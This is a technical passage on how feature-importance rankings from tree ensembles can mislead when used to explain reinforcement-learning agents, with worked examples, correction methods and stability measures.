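A surrogate can match an agent's actions perfectly and still use different variables. Kohler and colleagues fitted a tree to a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a simulator, and the tree's actions matched the rule's 100% of the time. They describe the rule as a timetable that applies set amounts of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. Yet every test in the tree compares a nitrogen variable with the days since planting, the weight of the grain, the growth stage or the biomass. Presumably these quantities change together as the crop grows, so comparing them can indicate the date. An agricultural expert confirmed that the importances fit agronomic principles. They may explain well why the timetable works, but the rule as described depends only on the number of days since sowing.

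A surrogate with high average fidelity can also disagree with the agent in the few states that decide an episode. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, a set of tools for analysing trained agents, point out that moving the paddle left or right only has an impact when it hits the ball. Suppose 4 steps in every 100 decide whether the paddle reaches the ball. A surrogate that disagrees with the agent on only those steps has a fidelity of 96% and misses every ball. Another surrogate with the same fidelity could disagree only when the ball is far away, and play as well as the agent.

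One remedy is to give more weight to rows in which the choice of action matters. This would also help with variables that rank low because they matter only in rare states. INTERPRETER can weight rows this way if the original network estimates the value of each action, meaning the future reward it expects after taking it. The weight is the average value of the actions minus the value of the worst one, so a row has no weight if all the actions are equally good. In Kohler and colleagues' experiments, trees of the same size played about equally well with and without the weights, so weighting may not produce better copies. It would still change the importances, which would then describe mainly the states where a mistake loses a lot of expected reward. A simpler step is to report fidelity separately for those states, which could be found with Sequeira and Gervasio's "riskiness" measure. They prefer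 to compute it as the gap in value between the best and the worst action.

### Rankings of rewards, outcomes and settings

Rankings from a tree's own splits are not a standard way to explain an agent's actions. Saulières divides the work on feature importance for single actions into three groups: heat maps over images, general-purpose methods such as SHAP, and comparisons with an altered state in which the agent would have acted differently. Several recent studies fit tree ensembles to data about agents, but the ensembles often predict something other than the action.

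*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) trains an agent to adjust a machine that takes over the work of a child's heart and lungs. A separate XGBoost model predicts the future reward after each of three possible actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Feature importances from these models would not explain the agent's choices, even though the models make up the whole policy. Suppose the three models predict 5, 4 and 3 for a stable patient and 2, 1 and 0 for a very sick one. How sick the patient is would rank high in all three models, but the agent would choose the same action for both patients. Explaining the choice would require ranking the variables by their effect on the differences between the predictions.

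The reward model in *A Comparative Study of Bayesian Contextual Bandits for Real-Time Warehouse Sorter Optimization* (2026) has a similar limitation. It uses XGBoost to predict the reward in a parcel-sorting system, and SHAP ranks features related to volume and load highest. A busy warehouse may do badly whatever the agent chooses, so a variable can rank first without being a reason to choose one setting over another. The study therefore also fits a linear model with terms that combine the warehouse's condition with the agent's settings. Most of the largest coefficients are for these terms, which is better evidence that the best settings depend on the warehouse's condition.

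Sequeira and Gervasio use XGBoost to predict an agent's internal measures in a StarCraft II battle, such as its expected reward and its confidence in its choice, from features of the battle. SHAP then indicates which features affect each measure. This could explain why the agent is confident in a choice without explaining the choice itself. In *AI Agent for Source Finding by SoFiA-2 for SKA-SDC2* (2025), the agent adjusts the settings of a program that searches telescope data for radio sources, and a random forest ranks those settings. Because the settings are the agent's outputs, the ranking indicates which of its decisions matter, not what it bases them on.

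Researchers have also fitted boosted trees to records of language-model behaviour. *AgentStop* (2026) trains XGBoost models to predict, after a certain step, whether a language-model agent's run should continue, so that energy isn't spent on runs not worth finishing. Each combination of agent, task and step has its own model, so any ranking would apply only to that combination. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) predicts whether an expression survives when one language model writes it out and another reads it back. Its two classifiers score 0.81 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and SHAP values rank the features that predict success. It also reports whether a higher value of each feature goes with success or failure, which a gain ranking would not show.

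Both studies explain how runs turn out, not which action the model takes next. Explaining the next action with a tree ensemble would be harder, because trees need a table with a fixed set of variables, and a language-model agent reads text. Someone would first have to summarise the text as a set of variables, and anything left out of the summary could not appear in the ranking, however much the agent relied on it. Koirala and Fleming say their own method may not extend to inputs such as text and images.

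### The same policy can give opposite rankings

Importances also depend on the state distribution, which is how often each situation occurs in the data. For the agent whose action is 2 × angle + velocity, angle had 80% of the importance and velocity 20% when both variables were either −1 or +1. Now suppose that the agent has the same policy but keeps the angle close to zero, always at −0.25 or +0.25, while velocity is still −1 or +1.

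The actions are now 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, with 25 rows for each combination, and the total squared error around their mean of zero is 125. A first split on velocity would reduce the error by 100 and one on angle by only 25, so the software chooses velocity. Splitting each of the two resulting groups on angle then removes 12.5 per group, or 25 in total. Velocity therefore has 80% of the total gain and angle has 20%.

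| | Angle is ±1 | Angle is ±0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| First split | Angle | Velocity |
| Total gain, angle | 400 | 25 |
| Total gain, velocity | 100 | 100 |
| Shares, angle to velocity | 80:20 | 20:80 |

In this example, a variable's total gain is proportional to its squared coefficient times its variance. The coefficients are 2 for the angle and 1 for the velocity in both logs, but the angle's variance has fallen from 1 to 0.0625, which more than offsets its larger coefficient. With angles of ±0.5 the two variables would tie, and with angles of ±0.05 the angle's share would be about 1%. Yet if a gust of wind pushed the angle to 1, the agent would respond twice as strongly as it would to a velocity of 1.

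A variable that the agent controls well can therefore look unimportant. This is a problem for explanations of control tasks, because the variable an agent controls most tightly is often the one that matters most to its performance. A skilled CartPole agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so the angle varies less in its log than in the log of a poor agent, which lets the pole swing widely before it falls. If we fitted ensembles to both logs, the angle might rank higher for the poor agent even if both agents responded to it in the same way.

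The data behind a ranking may also come from states that the finished agent seldom visits. Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues trained their forests on stored episodes in which a fifth of the actions were random, but the agents they tested afterwards did not act at random. Standard impurity importances for those forests would reflect the wobbles caused by the random actions. INTERPRETER's data come largely from states reached by earlier versions of the tree, some of which may have played badly.

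Comparisons between agents are affected too, including those that use SHAP instead of gain. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) describes an agent that changes a data record step by step until a classifier assigns it a different class. The study compares feature rankings with and without an extra input to see how that input affects the agent. It averages the importances over a random sample of the states that the agent visits. If each version of the agent has its own sample, a variable could move up the ranking because the agent relies on it more, or because the agent visits states where that variable varies more.

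Reporting each variable's variance next to its importance would help readers notice this. In the example, dividing the shares by the variances gives 20/0.0625 = 320 for angle and 80/1 = 80 for velocity, which restores the ratio of 4 to 1. The correction is exact here because the policy is linear and the two variables are independent, but few real policies are this simple.

If researchers can run the policy, they can instead choose a common set of states, record what each agent would do in them and fit the ensembles to those actions. Differences between the rankings then can't come from the agents having visited different states. But the common set may include states that an agent never reaches, and its behaviour there may be arbitrary because training never corrected it. With only a log, researchers can rank the variables only over the states it contains.

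## When does the ranking misstate what the tree model relies on?

A ranking can mislead even when it describes the model that picks the actions and the log covers the right states. The software assigns importance to the variables it splits on, and its choice of variable depends partly on how many values the variable has, whether other variables carry the same information, and which split came first.

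### Variables with many possible split points

To find a split, the software tries every threshold on every available variable and keeps the best result. A variable with many distinct values has more thresholds, and so more chances to look useful by accident. Suppose four rows reach a node, two with a push to the left and two with a push to the right, and neither of the two available variables is related to the push. One variable is a coin flip, which separates the pushes perfectly with probability 1/8. The other is continuous, so it puts the rows in a random order. A threshold can separate the pushes perfectly if the order is left, left, right, right or the reverse, which are 2 of the 6 possible orders, so the probability is 1/3. Deep trees have many nodes this small.

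A feature whose categories have no natural order offers even more splits, because the software can divide the categories into any two groups. Two categories allow 1 split, 4 allow 7, and 20 allow 524,287.

*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) reports tests on simulated tables of 120 rows, each with one continuous variable and four others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first 1,000 runs, the outcome was a coin flip, so all five variables should have had the same importance, but average impurity importance was much higher for the continuous variable and those with many categories. In another 1,000 runs, only the two-category variable affected the outcome, changing its probability from 0.3 to 0.7. That variable's average importance was only slightly higher than before, and it could not be identified from the ranking.

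A short calculation helps explain this failure. Knowing the informative variable lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.42, a fall of 0.08. But a fully grown tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single outcome, so the impurity falls by the full 0.5. If the tree splits on the informative variable at the root, that variable gets 16% of the importance and the four noise variables share the other 84%, or 21% each on average. The informative variable can't gain more importance further down, because it has only two categories and the tree can split on it only once.

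Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the credit that noise variables can collect. For trees with a maximum depth of d and at least m rows in every leaf, trained on n rows and p variables, their expected total importance is at most

C × d × log(np) / m

where C is a constant. The proof assumes that the noise variables are independent of the relevant ones. At a given depth, requiring 100 rows per leaf instead of 1 lowers the limit a hundredfold, whereas adding more variables raises it only slowly. In a simulation with 200 rows and the same five kinds of variable, the importance of the noise variables dropped sharply as Li and colleagues raised the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50.

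How much this bias matters depends partly on how randomly the agent acts. If the agent always takes the same action in the same state, and the log contains everything it observes, the relevant variables can eventually separate all the actions. Noise variables then get credit mainly in small nodes, where they may separate the actions equally well by chance. Random actions leave variation that no input variable explains, so deep trees trained on the exploratory episodes of Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues would need some splits just to fit the random actions. But the bias is unlikely to explain why the pole variables outrank the cart variables in CartPole, because all four are continuous.

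A meaningless column can rank well. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID. The ID received a sizeable share of the importance, even after random shuffling. An episode number left in an agent's log by mistake could also rank well.

### Corrections that use new rows

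The software chooses each split because it fits the training rows, then scores the split on the same rows. Most corrections instead score the splits on rows the tree was not trained on. Random forests usually have such rows available, because each tree usually trains on a random sample that leaves out about 37% of the rows, called the out-of-bag rows.

Recomputing the fall in impurity on the out-of-bag rows hardly helps by itself. Suppose a tree splits on a noise variable, adding 1 to its prediction when the variable is low and subtracting 1 when it is high. On four new rows, the actions are −3 and 1 where the variable is low and 3 and −1 where it is high. The tree has the direction wrong, since the low group averages −1 and the high group 1. But because the two averages differ, splitting the new rows still lowers their variance from 5 to 4, and the split is credited with 1.

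Li and colleagues show that impurity importance is the average product of a variable's contribution and the true action. Their correction, MDI-oob, computes this average on the out-of-bag rows instead of the training rows. In the example the average is −1, so the split lowers the variable's score because it predicts in the wrong direction. Over many new rows, a noise variable's contributions are unrelated to the actions, so its score should be close to zero.

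To test the correction, Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows with 50 variables. The first variable had 2 possible values, the second 3, and so on up to 51. They picked the five relevant variables from the first ten, so all five had few values. They scored each ranking by its AUC, which is how often a relevant variable ranked above a noise variable. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one averages 0.5.

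Boosted trees need separate evidence because they are trained differently. *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* repeats the simulation with XGBoost, using 400 trees of depth 4 and λ = 1. It shows that total gain can also be written as a sum over the training rows, and corrects total gain by computing that sum on 1,000 validation rows instead.

| Ensemble | Type of outcome | AUC, standard importance | AUC, corrected importance |
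|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, at least 1 row per leaf (Li and colleagues) | Two classes | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Forest, at least 1 row per leaf | Number | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Forest, at least 100 rows per leaf | Two classes | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Forest, at least 100 rows per leaf | Number | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| XGBoost, depth 4 (Sun) | Two classes | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost, depth 4 | Number | 0.23 | 0.64 |

In forests with tiny leaves, the standard ranking is almost reversed. Larger leaves remove much of the bias without a new formula. XGBoost's total gain does better than impurity importance in the deep forests, but when the outcome has two classes it is no better than guessing. The numerical outcome is an extreme case, because the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal. In that case, the correction for deep forests removes the bias toward noise variables, but the relevant ones still can't be identified.

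The simulation was designed to be hard for the standard scores. On genomic data with simulated numerical outcomes, the correction raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.98 for deep forests, but only from 0.92 to 0.96 for XGBoost. An XGBoost ranking of similar continuous variables may therefore need little correction.

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, prove that a variable's impurity importance in one tree, divided by the variance of the outcome, is an R². It is the share of the variance that remains explained if we keep only the splits on that variable. For the agent whose action was 2 × angle + velocity, angle's 80% is such an R². Like any measure of fit computed on training data, this R² is too high.

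Their replacement, MDI+, treats every split in a tree as a variable in a regression and adds the original input variables as linear terms. It shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting, then predicts each row using coefficients estimated without that row. A variable's score is the accuracy of the predictions from its own terms. In simulations based on real datasets, MDI+ often had an AUC more than 10% higher than the next-best method's. Agarwal and colleagues also ran a test in which only a binary variable affected the outcome and the four noise variables had more possible values. Of the methods they compared, only standard impurity importance failed to identify the binary variable.

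Strobl and colleagues instead change how the trees grow. Their forest chooses each split variable with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. It also samples rows without replacement, because drawing some rows two or three times exaggerates accidental patterns. With both changes, the forest split on all five noise variables about equally often. In the simulation with one informative variable, the error rate fell from 40% to 34%, where 30% is the best possible, so the noise splits in the ordinary forest had also made its predictions worse. Researchers can retrain a surrogate model with these changes, but applying them to a tree policy would produce a different policy.

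Estimating the bias and subtracting it takes less computation. Researchers can add a shuffled copy of each variable, which has the same values but no link to the action, and measure how much importance the copy receives. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a version of this approach that takes almost no longer than computing the standard score.

Which score to use depends on whether the reader wants to understand the agent that produced a log or the forest fitted to it. A forest that splits on passenger ID can give different predictions for different IDs, and a forest policy that splits on noise may likewise change its action when the noise changes. MDI-oob gives such a variable a score near zero, which is right for studying the agent, but someone checking the forest as a policy would miss a real dependence.

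The standard score probably exaggerates how much the forest depends on a feature, because accidental patterns in different trees partly cancel while the importance credited to them only accumulates. MDI+ is a less direct measure of the policy, since it scores a regression with extra terms rather than the forest that picks the actions.

### Duplicated and correlated variables

Suppose one variable has 60% of the gain and another has 40%. Now suppose the log records the first variable twice, for example as the pole's angle in degrees and in radians. Any split on one copy could be made on the other instead, so the 60% may be divided between them.

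Suppose one variable has 60% of the total importance and another has 40%, and a copy of the first is then added to the data. In a random forest, the random subset of variables at a node often includes only one of the two copies. Over many trees, each copy will get about half the splits and about 30% of the importance. The variable with 40% then ranks first, although neither the agent nor its behaviour has changed. The copies' combined share may rise a little above 60%, because a node is more likely to have at least one of them available, but each copy can still have much less importance than the other variable.

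Boosted trees usually compare all the variables at every split. If the software breaks ties by taking the first column, one copy keeps the whole 60% and the other gets nothing. The two original variables are now in the right order, but someone might conclude that the second copy contains no useful information. Similarly, a column that measures the same quantity with slightly more noise may lose almost every split, even though it would predict the actions nearly as well on its own. If the user limits each tree to a random subset of columns, the credit spreads across the copies, as it does in a forest.

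When two variables are nearly identical, a surrogate's ranking of them does not show which one the agent uses. In Kohler and colleagues' Pong data, for instance, the opponent's position and the ball's are almost identical, so a boosted surrogate could assign nearly all the importance to either.

Adding up the copies' scores restores the 60% in both kinds of ensemble when the scores are total gain or impurity importance, since these are sums over splits. If the copies share the splits at random, each copy's average gain per split stays about the same, so those averages don't need to be added up.

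Partly correlated variables are harder to deal with. Agarwal and colleagues simulated 250 rows and 100 variables, of which 50 were correlated with one another and the rest were independent noise. Six of the correlated variables, plus random noise, determined the outcome. When the six accounted for only 10% of the outcome's variance and the correlations were strong, impurity importance ranked the noise variables above them. The correlated variables offered similar splits, so the splits were divided among them, while the noise variables received a growing share. When the six accounted for 40% of the variance, they ranked only narrowly above the noise variables. Both MDI+ and MDI-oob ranked the six highest at every level of correlation.

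Correlation can raise a variable's importance as well as lower it. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) found in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* that forests are more likely to split on correlated variables. The two findings are compatible because a variable with no effect of its own can stand in for a correlated variable that has one, particularly when the random subset at a node leaves out the variable with the effect. Importance then shifts to the stand-in, even if the combined importance of the two variables falls. Simply adding their importances cannot correct this when each variable also carries some information of its own. Li and colleagues leave correlated variables as an open question for MDI-oob.

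### Interactions

Suppose an agent pushes right (+1) if angle and velocity have the same sign and left (−1) if they have opposite signs. Its action is the product of the two signs, so it depends equally on both. A log contains 25 rows for each of the four sign combinations, so the mean action is zero and the total squared error around it is 100.

A split on angle leaves 25 right pushes and 25 left pushes on each side, so the gain is zero. A split on velocity also has zero gain. If the software splits on angle anyway, splitting each half on velocity separates the actions perfectly and removes 50 units of error per half. Velocity gets 100% of the importance and angle gets 0%. Splitting on velocity first would reverse these percentages.

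Angle therefore has an importance of zero even though the tree cannot predict the action without it. A variable with zero importance may still be used in a split, so readers also need to check the split counts. Software that requires a positive gain would stop before the first split and miss the rule.

Real logs are rarely so balanced, but a small imbalance doesn't make the ranking much fairer. Suppose both variables are positive in 27 rows, only angle is positive in 23, and each of the other two combinations has 25. A first split on angle has a gain of 0.16, and one on velocity has a gain of less than 0.001. The software therefore splits on angle first, yet velocity still gets 99.8% of the total gain. If there were instead 23 rows where only velocity is positive and 25 where only angle is, angle would get 99.8%.

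A forest reduces this problem because its trees train on different samples and consider different subsets of variables. Some will split on angle first and others on velocity, so the average importances will be closer to 50:50. Boosting on the full table does not reduce it, because each new tree would repeat the splits of the first, as in the earlier example.

### The fever-and-cough example

A variable's importance can fall when the model starts to rely on it more, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee call inconsistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) illustrates this with two small trees that predict a score from whether a patient has a fever and a cough. An earlier version, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), specifies that all four combinations of symptoms are equally common and that the trees predict the score perfectly.

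In model A, the score is 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The mean is 20 and the variance is 1,200. The tree splits on fever first. Patients without a fever all score 0, while those with a fever average 40, with a variance of 1,600. Half the patients have a fever, so the remaining variance is 800, and the split on fever gains 1,200 − 800 = 400. The split on cough removes the remaining 800, so cough accounts for 800/1,200, or 67%, of the total gain.

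Model B adds 10 to the score whenever the patient has a cough. The scores are 0 for neither symptom, 0 for fever alone, 10 for cough alone and 90 for both, with a mean of 25 and a variance of 1,425. A first split on cough would remove 625 of that variance and a first split on fever only 400, so the software now starts with cough. The split on fever then removes the remaining 800. Cough's share of the total reduction has dropped to 625/1,425, or 44%.

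| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First split | Fever | Cough |
| Gain, fever | 400 | 800 |
| Gain, cough | 800 | 625 |
| Cough's share | 67% | 44% |
| Average change in score from adding a fever | 40 | 40 |
| Average change in score from adding a cough | 40 | 50 |

Cough affects the score more in model B than in model A, and more than fever does, yet it ranks second in model B. Its measured importance fell because it moved to the top of the tree. When two variables work mainly in combination, the first split gets credit only for what its variable predicts alone, and the second gets credit for the added effect of combining the two.

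The drop also depends on how the software broke a tie. In model A, splitting first on cough would have been just as good as splitting first on fever. If the software had done so, cough's importance would have risen from 33% to 44%. The example therefore shows that importance doesn't always rise with reliance, not that it usually falls. So when researchers compare charts from two versions of an agent and cart position has a smaller share in the newer one, the new policy may still react to it more strongly than the old one did.

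### What holds for totally randomised trees

Some of these faults come from greedy splitting (taking the best available split at each node). In 2013, Louppe and colleagues proved what impurity importance measures without it. Their theorem covers totally randomised trees, which split each node on a variable drawn at random from those not yet used on the path, regardless of the action. It assumes that all variables are categorical, that each split creates one branch per category, that the trees grow until they have used every variable, and that both the data and the number of trees are unlimited.

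Under these conditions, the importance of a variable X for an action Y is

I(X) = (1/p) × Σ [average of I(X; Y | B) over all sets B of k other variables]

where the sum runs over k from 0 to p − 1, and p is the number of variables. I(X; Y | B) is the conditional mutual information, or how much X reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the variables in B. The formula averages what X adds alone, what it adds to one other variable, and so on up to all the others, with equal weight for each size of set.

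The importances therefore add up to the total information that the variables carry about the action. A variable has zero importance only if it adds no information about the action to any set of the others, including the empty set. Adding irrelevant variables doesn't change the importances of the relevant ones.

The formula keeps the same form with variance in place of information, so it also applies to the examples above. When the output is the product of two signs, each variable explains none of the variance alone and all of it once the other is known, so each gets 50%. In model A, cough reduces the variance by 400 if it comes first and 800 if it comes second, an average of 600, or 50% of the total. In model B, the reductions are 625 and 1,025, an average of 825, or 58%, so cough's importance now rises with its effect on the score.

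Duplicate features still change the ranking. Suppose we enter angle twice in the product example and choose the order of the three columns at random. Velocity completes the combination unless it comes first, so its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and each copy of angle gets 1/6.

Greedy boosted trees don't meet the conditions of the theorem. They choose the best split instead of a random one, so an informative variable that is always slightly worse than another may never be used. They split at thresholds, may return to the same variable several times, and usually stop at a limited depth. Their penalties can prevent splits, and every tree after the first predicts the remaining errors instead of the action. The theorem's guarantees that relevant variables have positive scores and irrelevant ones have zero scores therefore don't apply to them.

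With limited data, noise variables receive some importance even in totally randomised trees, because small groups of rows differ by chance. A variable with more categories splits the rows into more and smaller groups, which increases this effect. Choosing split variables at random removes the competition between variables but not this bias, so measuring importance on rows not used for training would still be useful.

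### Variable encoding in Acrobot and Lunar Lander

The same faults suggest other explanations for two rankings from Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues. The links' angular velocities ranked highest for Acrobot, and the leg contacts scored low for Lunar Lander. The simulations encode some quantities differently from others, which may have affected these rankings.

Like Pendulum, Acrobot represents each angle by its sine and cosine but each angular velocity by a single number. If an angle had 30% of the total importance, split equally between its sine and cosine, both would rank below an angular velocity with 20%. The simplest check is to add the two scores for each angle. If the angular velocities still come first, splitting the angles into two variables can't be the reason they rank first.

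The relative importance of an angle's sine and cosine can also mislead, because it depends on where zero is set. Suppose an agent pushes one way for angles between 0° and 180° and the other way for the rest. A tree can reproduce this rule with one split on the sine, so the cosine gets no importance. If we redefine zero so that every angle increases by 45°, the agent behaves as before, but the boundary now falls where the sine and cosine are equal, and the tree needs splits on both.

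Using the angle itself as a single variable avoids this, but it gives almost identical positions on either side of 180° values at opposite ends of the scale. Fitting one ensemble with each encoding would show whether the rank of the angles depends on the encoding. Both encodings describe the same arm positions, so a large difference in rank would come from how the trees use the numbers.

In Lunar Lander, each leg-contact variable is either 0 or 1, and it is rarely 1 because the craft spends most of its time in the air. Having only one threshold to split on lowers the variable's importance, and being rarely 1 lowers it further. If a contact is active in a fraction q of the rows, and the average action differs by D between rows with and without contact, splitting on it reduces the variance by q(1 − q)D². With q = 0.02, this is about 0.02D². A height threshold that divides the rows in half and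 changes the average action by only D/3 would reduce the variance by about 0.028D² and would rank higher. Nembrini and colleagues report a similar bias in genetics, where impurity importance favours variants whose rarer form is relatively common.

To test whether rarity explains the low scores, researchers could refit the forest to a log with many more landings, so that the leg contacts are active in about half the rows. Adding shuffled copies of the contact variables would show how much importance such variables receive by chance. If the real contacts scored no higher than their copies, rarity alone would be a poor explanation. The agent might ignore leg contact, or the forest might get the same information from height and speed, since a landed craft is always low and nearly still.

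## Does the ranking stay the same after retraining?

The order of two similar variables in a ranking can depend on which one the software happened to split on first. Training the ensemble again shows how much of the ranking depends on this kind of chance. But "retraining" can mean four different things, and a ranking may stay the same under one and change under another.

| What changes | What stays the same | Where differences come from |
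|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Agent, data and settings | Random choices of rows, variables or thresholds while the trees grow |
| Data sample | Agent and settings | Which recorded steps the trees train on |
| Settings | Agent and data | The researcher's choices, such as the number and depth of the trees |
| The agent itself | Usually the settings | A new policy, which also produces new data |

In a random forest, the seed determines which rows each tree trains on and which variables it may consider at each node. Even with a fixed seed, the result can change with the number of processor cores. Oh (2026), in *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain*, ran 15 variable-selection methods on one core and again on ten. VSURF, a method based on random forests, selected different variables on 24 of 26 datasets because its parallel and sequential modes draw different random numbers.

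Researchers can change the sample by drawing rows at random or leaving some out. With an agent's log, they should leave out whole episodes. The state in CartPole barely changes from one step to the next, so if they drop a random fifth of the steps, nearly every missing step still has a close neighbour in the data. The ranking will then hardly change, even if new episodes would have changed it.

Changing the settings can change the importances even when training involves no randomness. In the earlier example, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 increased angle's share of the total gain from 80% to 93%. A fair comparison uses settings that produce about equally accurate models, since a poor model's ranking isn't evidence against a good model's.

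Retraining the agent introduces more variation than refitting the tree ensemble to the same agent's data. The agent's neural network starts from random weights, and the agent explores at random from random starting states, so a second run can produce a different policy. The new policy also visits different states, which can reorder the importances even if both policies respond to every variable in the same way. A changed ranking may therefore correctly reflect a difference between the agents. After a refit to the same agent's data, a changed ranking can only come from the tree model or the sample.

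If the ensemble is itself the policy and learns while it plays, as in the experiments by Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, a new seed changes the trees, the policy and the data together.

### Why boosted trees can repeat a ranking exactly

By default, XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree, so training has no random step. The same table and settings normally give the same trees, whatever the seed. Identical rankings across 100 seeds therefore show only that the seed has no effect.

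In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the random forest's average test error had a standard deviation of 0.005 goals across five seeds. For XGBoost, the standard deviation was 0.000.

A made-up log shows how fragile such a ranking can be. It has 200 CartPole steps, 100 with a push to the left and 100 with a push to the right. The signs of the pole's angle and angular velocity each match the push in 190 steps. At least one sign matches in every step, and each sign fails to match five left pushes and five right pushes.

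A first split on either angle or velocity lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.095, so the two variables tie. If the software breaks ties by taking the first column, and that column is angle, the tree splits on angle first and then splits both groups on velocity, which lowers the impurity to 0.05. Angle then accounts for 0.405 of the total reduction of 0.45, or 90%, and velocity for 10%, whatever the random seed.

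But if we delete a single row in which velocity failed, velocity becomes the slightly better first split, and its share of the importance rises from 10% to 91%. Swapping the two columns in the original table also reverses the ranking, giving velocity 90%, even though the trees before and after the swap have the same four leaves and make identical predictions.

Turning on row or column sampling lets the seed affect training, but it also changes the ensemble, which matters if the ensemble is a policy already in use. Shuffling the column order and resampling whole episodes are better tests of such a model because they leave its settings unchanged.

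### Measures of agreement

*A Novel Evaluation Methodology for Supervised Feature Ranking Algorithms* (Overschie, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of result: a score for each variable, a set of selected variables, and an order of the variables. Each needs its own measure of stability. For importance rankings, researchers mostly compare the orders or the sets of top-ranked variables.

Spearman's correlation compares two orders of n variables through the difference d between each variable's two ranks:

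ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Kendall's correlation has the same range but counts pairs. If C pairs of variables are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so one long move counts more heavily. If the top variable of 11 falls to last place and the others each move up one, Spearman's correlation is 0.50 and Kendall's is 0.64.

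Spearman's and Kendall's correlations give the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top. Suppose a log has 100 variables, and after each retraining the same ten come first in the same order, while the other 90 are noise and fall in a new random order. Spearman's correlation between the rankings will average only 0.27 and Kendall's 0.19, even though the ten variables a reader cares about have kept their ranks.

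Unused variables can make a ranking look more stable than it is. Suppose the ensemble uses the same ten of 100 variables after each retraining, and the software lists the 90 unused ones last, in column order. Even if the ten used variables come out in a random order each time, Spearman's correlation between two rankings will average 0.999. Leaving out variables that neither ensemble uses avoids this.

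Rank correlations also don't reflect how far apart the scores are. They count a swap between variables with 30.1% and 29.9% of the importance the same as a swap between variables with 60% and 10%, although the first may happen in every run without harm and the second would change the explanation. Printing the range of each score next to the correlation lets readers tell the two cases apart.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked variables that two rankings have in common. It measures what most readers want to know, but its value depends heavily on k. With 11 variables, two random top-2 lists overlap by 18% on average, while any two top-9 lists overlap by at least 78%.

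Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown proposed a stability index in 2018 that corrects for this. For lists of equal length, it reduces to

Φ = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

where r is the number of variables that two lists share, averaged over all pairs of lists, and k²/n is the number they would share by chance. The full version also handles lists of different lengths. Identical lists score 1 and random ones average 0. The two top-9 lists with a 78% overlap score −0.22, slightly worse than chance.

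The index still ignores the order within the lists, and it can change with k if the cutoff falls between two variables of nearly equal importance. Duplicate variables also lower it. If one run lists angle in degrees and the next lists angle in radians, this counts as a disagreement, although the two lists contain the same information.

Averaging over many pairs of runs can also hide a pattern. Suppose five of ten runs produce one ranking and the other five produce its reverse. The average Spearman correlation between pairs is −0.11, which looks like random noise, even though every run produced one of the same two rankings. A table of how often each variable takes each rank would reveal this.

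### Four rankings for Hopper

Koirala and Fleming compared rankings on two simulated walking robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. For each robot they fitted their return-weighted and return-conditioned policies to two logs, one from an expert controller and one from a medium-quality controller. That gives four rankings per robot. For Hopper, four of the state variables have these ranks:

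| Variable | Return-weighted, expert | Return-weighted, medium | Return-conditioned, expert | Return-conditioned, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot joint, angular velocity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Foot joint, angle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Torso, vertical velocity | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Torso, height | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The top two variables are the same in all four Hopper rankings, and Koirala and Fleming report the same agreement for Walker2d. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because Hopper's state has 11 variables, and four random orderings of them would all have the same first two, in the same order, less than once in a million tries.

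The lower ranks vary more. The torso's vertical velocity ranges from third to fifth and its height from fourth to sixth. If we rank only these four variables against one another, the first three columns give the same order. The return-conditioned ranking on medium data swaps the two torso variables, so its Spearman correlation with each of the others is 0.8 and its Kendall correlation is 0.67.

These figures look better than they should, because ranking four variables among themselves ignores any others that moved in between them. Agreement at the top of the ranking is therefore a much weaker result than agreement overall. Given the ranks in the table, the Spearman correlation between the two return-weighted rankings over all 11 variables could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.97, depending on where the other seven rank.

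Some of the movement may come from the return-conditioned policies' two extra inputs, the return-to-go and the time step. If the ranking includes these inputs, they could have placed third and fourth on the expert data and pushed both torso variables down two places. The return-weighted policy has no extra inputs, so on medium data another state variable must have moved into third place.

The expert and medium logs come from two different controllers, so comparing them is the closest test of agent retraining. But the controllers differ in skill, whereas rerunning the same training would normally aim for the same skill. The controllers also visit different states. Switching between the two methods changes the number and depth of the trees, the inputs and the row weights all at once, so if a variable's rank changes, we can't tell from the table which of these caused it.

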